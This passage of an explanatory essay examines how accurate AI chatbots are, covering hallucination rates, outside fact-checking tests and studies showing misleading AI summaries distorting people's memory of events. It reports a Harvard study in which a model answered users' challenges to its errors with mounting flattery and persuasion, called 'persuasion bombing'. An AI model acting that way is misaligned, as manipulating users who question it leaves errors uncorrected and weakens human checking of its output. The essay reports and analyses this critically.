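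These percentages give the size of the improvement but not the number of errors left. Fortune, citing Mashable, adds that GPT-5 would still hallucinate about one time in ten on common tasks. If that figure comes from the same test as the 45%, GPT-4o's error rate was about 18%:

18% × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 10%

That would be a large improvement, but someone who asked ten questions a day would still get about one faulty answer a day. The 80% reduction can't be applied to the 10%, because it is relative to o3's error rate.

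The anonymised prompts presumably came from real users, which would make them closer to what people ask than the deliberately hard questions in Oumi's analysis of AI Overviews. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the prompts.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 and compared the factual accuracy of one of its newer Sol models with that of GPT-5.5 Instant. According to Chatbase, a company that sells chatbots to businesses, OpenAI warns that this test is meant to cover difficult cases and doesn't measure ChatGPT's overall accuracy.

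Repeating McCracken's TV cartoon test now wouldn't show much about whether chatbots have improved, because his column gives the correct answer, *Crusader Rabbit*, along with ChatGPT's wrong ones. A current chatbot could answer correctly by finding that column.

Outside testers have a different problem because companies replace their models so often. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims in the news and caught them repeating misinformation about wars, AI-generated images and royal fallings-out. Google replied that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a channel meant for developers. It said the same claims were "consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and to prompts that linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos.

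Google has a point about old models, but Full Fact replied that it can't tell which version people are using in apps or online. Ordinary users often can't tell either. Google's retest is also weak evidence, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. A fairer test would use new claims that Google hadn't seen.

At least one kind of absurd error came back after Google limited satire in AI Overviews. In February 2025, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*, an AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. One example doesn't show how common such errors were by then, and they may well have become much rarer.

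### The errors that are left

In June 2025, Axios reported on high-profile AI mistakes that kept embarrassing users. By May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that the main problem was false answers that sounded convincing. McCracken had made nearly the same argument about AI Overviews two years earlier. Axios gives no error rates, so its account of the change rests on interviews and examples.

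Its interviewees included Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition. He calls these systems "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise them for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction. He thinks training a model for anything other than truth makes it less truthful. This is a broader version of Kalai and colleagues' complaint about tests that reward guessing, but it is harder to check.

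The best examples in the Axios article are invented quotations. *The New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier in 2026, the AI reporter Benj Edwards lost his job for publishing AI-hallucinated quotes in a story about a rogue AI agent. Expertise like McCracken's in animation doesn't help with quotations. Even a writer who knows a lot about AI has to find the original or ask the person quoted to confirm that they said a particular sentence.

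These quotes, like the fake cases a lawyer presented in court, appeared where somebody was likely to check them. Nobody knows how many others are in documents with fewer readers.

Challenging the chatbot may not help. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more its replies used persuasion techniques such as flattery, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". Flattery is probably more effective than the insult McCracken got from Bing in 2023, since a user who is insulted can tell that something has gone wrong.

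Checking can also use up the time the tool was supposed to save. According to a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Axios suggests that if AI is right often enough, people might stop checking altogether. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that one AI draft in ten contains an error and that a careful worker catches 90% of them. One draft in a hundred then goes out with an error in it. Now suppose the model improves until only one draft in a hundred has an error, and the worker, who hardly ever finds anything, stops looking:

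- before: 10% of drafts wrong × 10% of errors missed = 1%
- after: 1% of drafts wrong × 100% of errors missed = 1%

In this example, the model has become ten times more accurate, but readers see as many errors as before. In practice, most people probably wouldn't stop checking completely, so readers would get some of the benefit. But the example shows why a model's lower error rate, which is what OpenAI reports, isn't enough to determine how many errors reach the public.

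Checking AI output can work when people have something to check it against. In a Yale School of Medicine study that Axios describes, first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students generally maintained the quality of their notes. Unlike most people who read an AI summary, they had already written their own notes. Two-thirds of the students found the AI notes helpful as a first draft, while 21% thought the tool might make it harder to learn to write a good note. If those students are right, later classes may be worse at noticing what a draft leaves out.

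### How a wrong summary affects memory

McCracken worried about readers who didn't know enough to spot a mistake. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington, looked at people who had seen the evidence for themselves. They first measured how bad AI summaries of a video were, then tested how a wrong summary affected people's memory of the event.

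For the first part, they used two nearly identical animated clips, each 25 seconds long and made with the engine of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In the clips, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for factual, neutral summaries, and 19 of the 20 they got didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central events.

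These results are very poor, but they come from two clips resembling silent films. They are little evidence of how chatbots answer questions in text, because describing a moving scene is a different task from recalling a date or summarising a web page.

In the second part, participants watched a clip in which the junction had either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, half of them read an accurate summary and the other half read one that described the wrong sign. They then answered questions about the original video. MrComputerScience (2026), in the newsletter post *AI Rewrote Your Memory. Got Bugged. Then Promised To Share The Wealth*, puts the number of participants at 328, while Neuroscience News gives 331. Both report that 83.6% of those who read the accurate summary remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

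The 84% and 45% recall figures come from different groups, though several reports describe them as a fall, as if the same people had known the answer and then lost it. There was apparently no third group that read no summary, and the accurate summary may have helped some people who had never noticed the sign. If 60% would have remembered it unaided, for example, the accurate summary raised recall by about 24 points and the misleading one lowered it by about 15. Some people in the misleading group may also have had no memory of the sign to distort, and simply took the answer from the text.

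Which of these happened matters little to McCracken's argument. Either way, a summary left many people with a false detail about something they had watched a day or two before. With more than 300 participants, a gap this large is hard to explain by chance.

The experiment is less informative about the mistakes that ChatGPT and Gemini made. Most of those were omissions, and the worst was leaving out the collision. The misleading summaries in the experiment changed a traffic sign, the sort of small detail that people don't watch closely. Someone who had seen a car hit a pedestrian would be much more likely to notice that a summary didn't mention it. MrComputerScience gives an example of an even more obvious error, one that no officer would come to remember as real. An AI-written police report said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in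 the background.

The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a human had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of the people told it was by an AI remembered the sign correctly, against 43.4% of those told it was by a human. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 82 people, so the difference is two or three people. With groups that small, the margin of error is around 15 percentage points either way, so knowing about the AI could help somewhat without the experiment detecting it. Neuroscience News therefore overstates the result when it concludes that this knowledge "offered zero cognitive defense". But the knowledge clearly didn't help enough, since more than half of the people who were told about the AI still got the sign wrong.

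An earlier MIT Media Lab study, which MrComputerScience also describes, found a similar effect with pictures. Among 200 participants, AI-edited visuals roughly doubled the number of false memories in the strongest condition, even though the images were labeled "enhanced image". That label is a poor warning because "enhanced" suggests the picture was made clearer rather than altered.

People who used AI more, or trusted it less, did no better in the traffic-sign experiment. This is a problem for the common safeguard of having a person check the output, at least when that person works from memory. SmarterArticles notes that police officers in several American states already file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. An officer who reads the draft first may check it against a memory that the draft has influenced. MrComputerScience sensibly recommends writing down what one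 remembers before opening the summary. It would be better to replay the recording, which the participants in the experiment apparently couldn't do.

Neither precaution helps much when people ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, because they have no memory of it to write down. They may rely on general scepticism instead, but *First Impressions* (2026) suggests that this protects them less than they think. Its participants read AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most said they were sceptical of the summaries, ranked them below the reviews, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

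The researchers doubt that confidence scores and AI labels would fix this, because those are designed to make people more sceptical and these participants already were. They suggest prompting users to think about how the summary has affected their decision. The study was about influence on decisions, not false beliefs, and an accurate summary may deserve its influence. But people who think they have ignored a summary have little reason to go back and check it.
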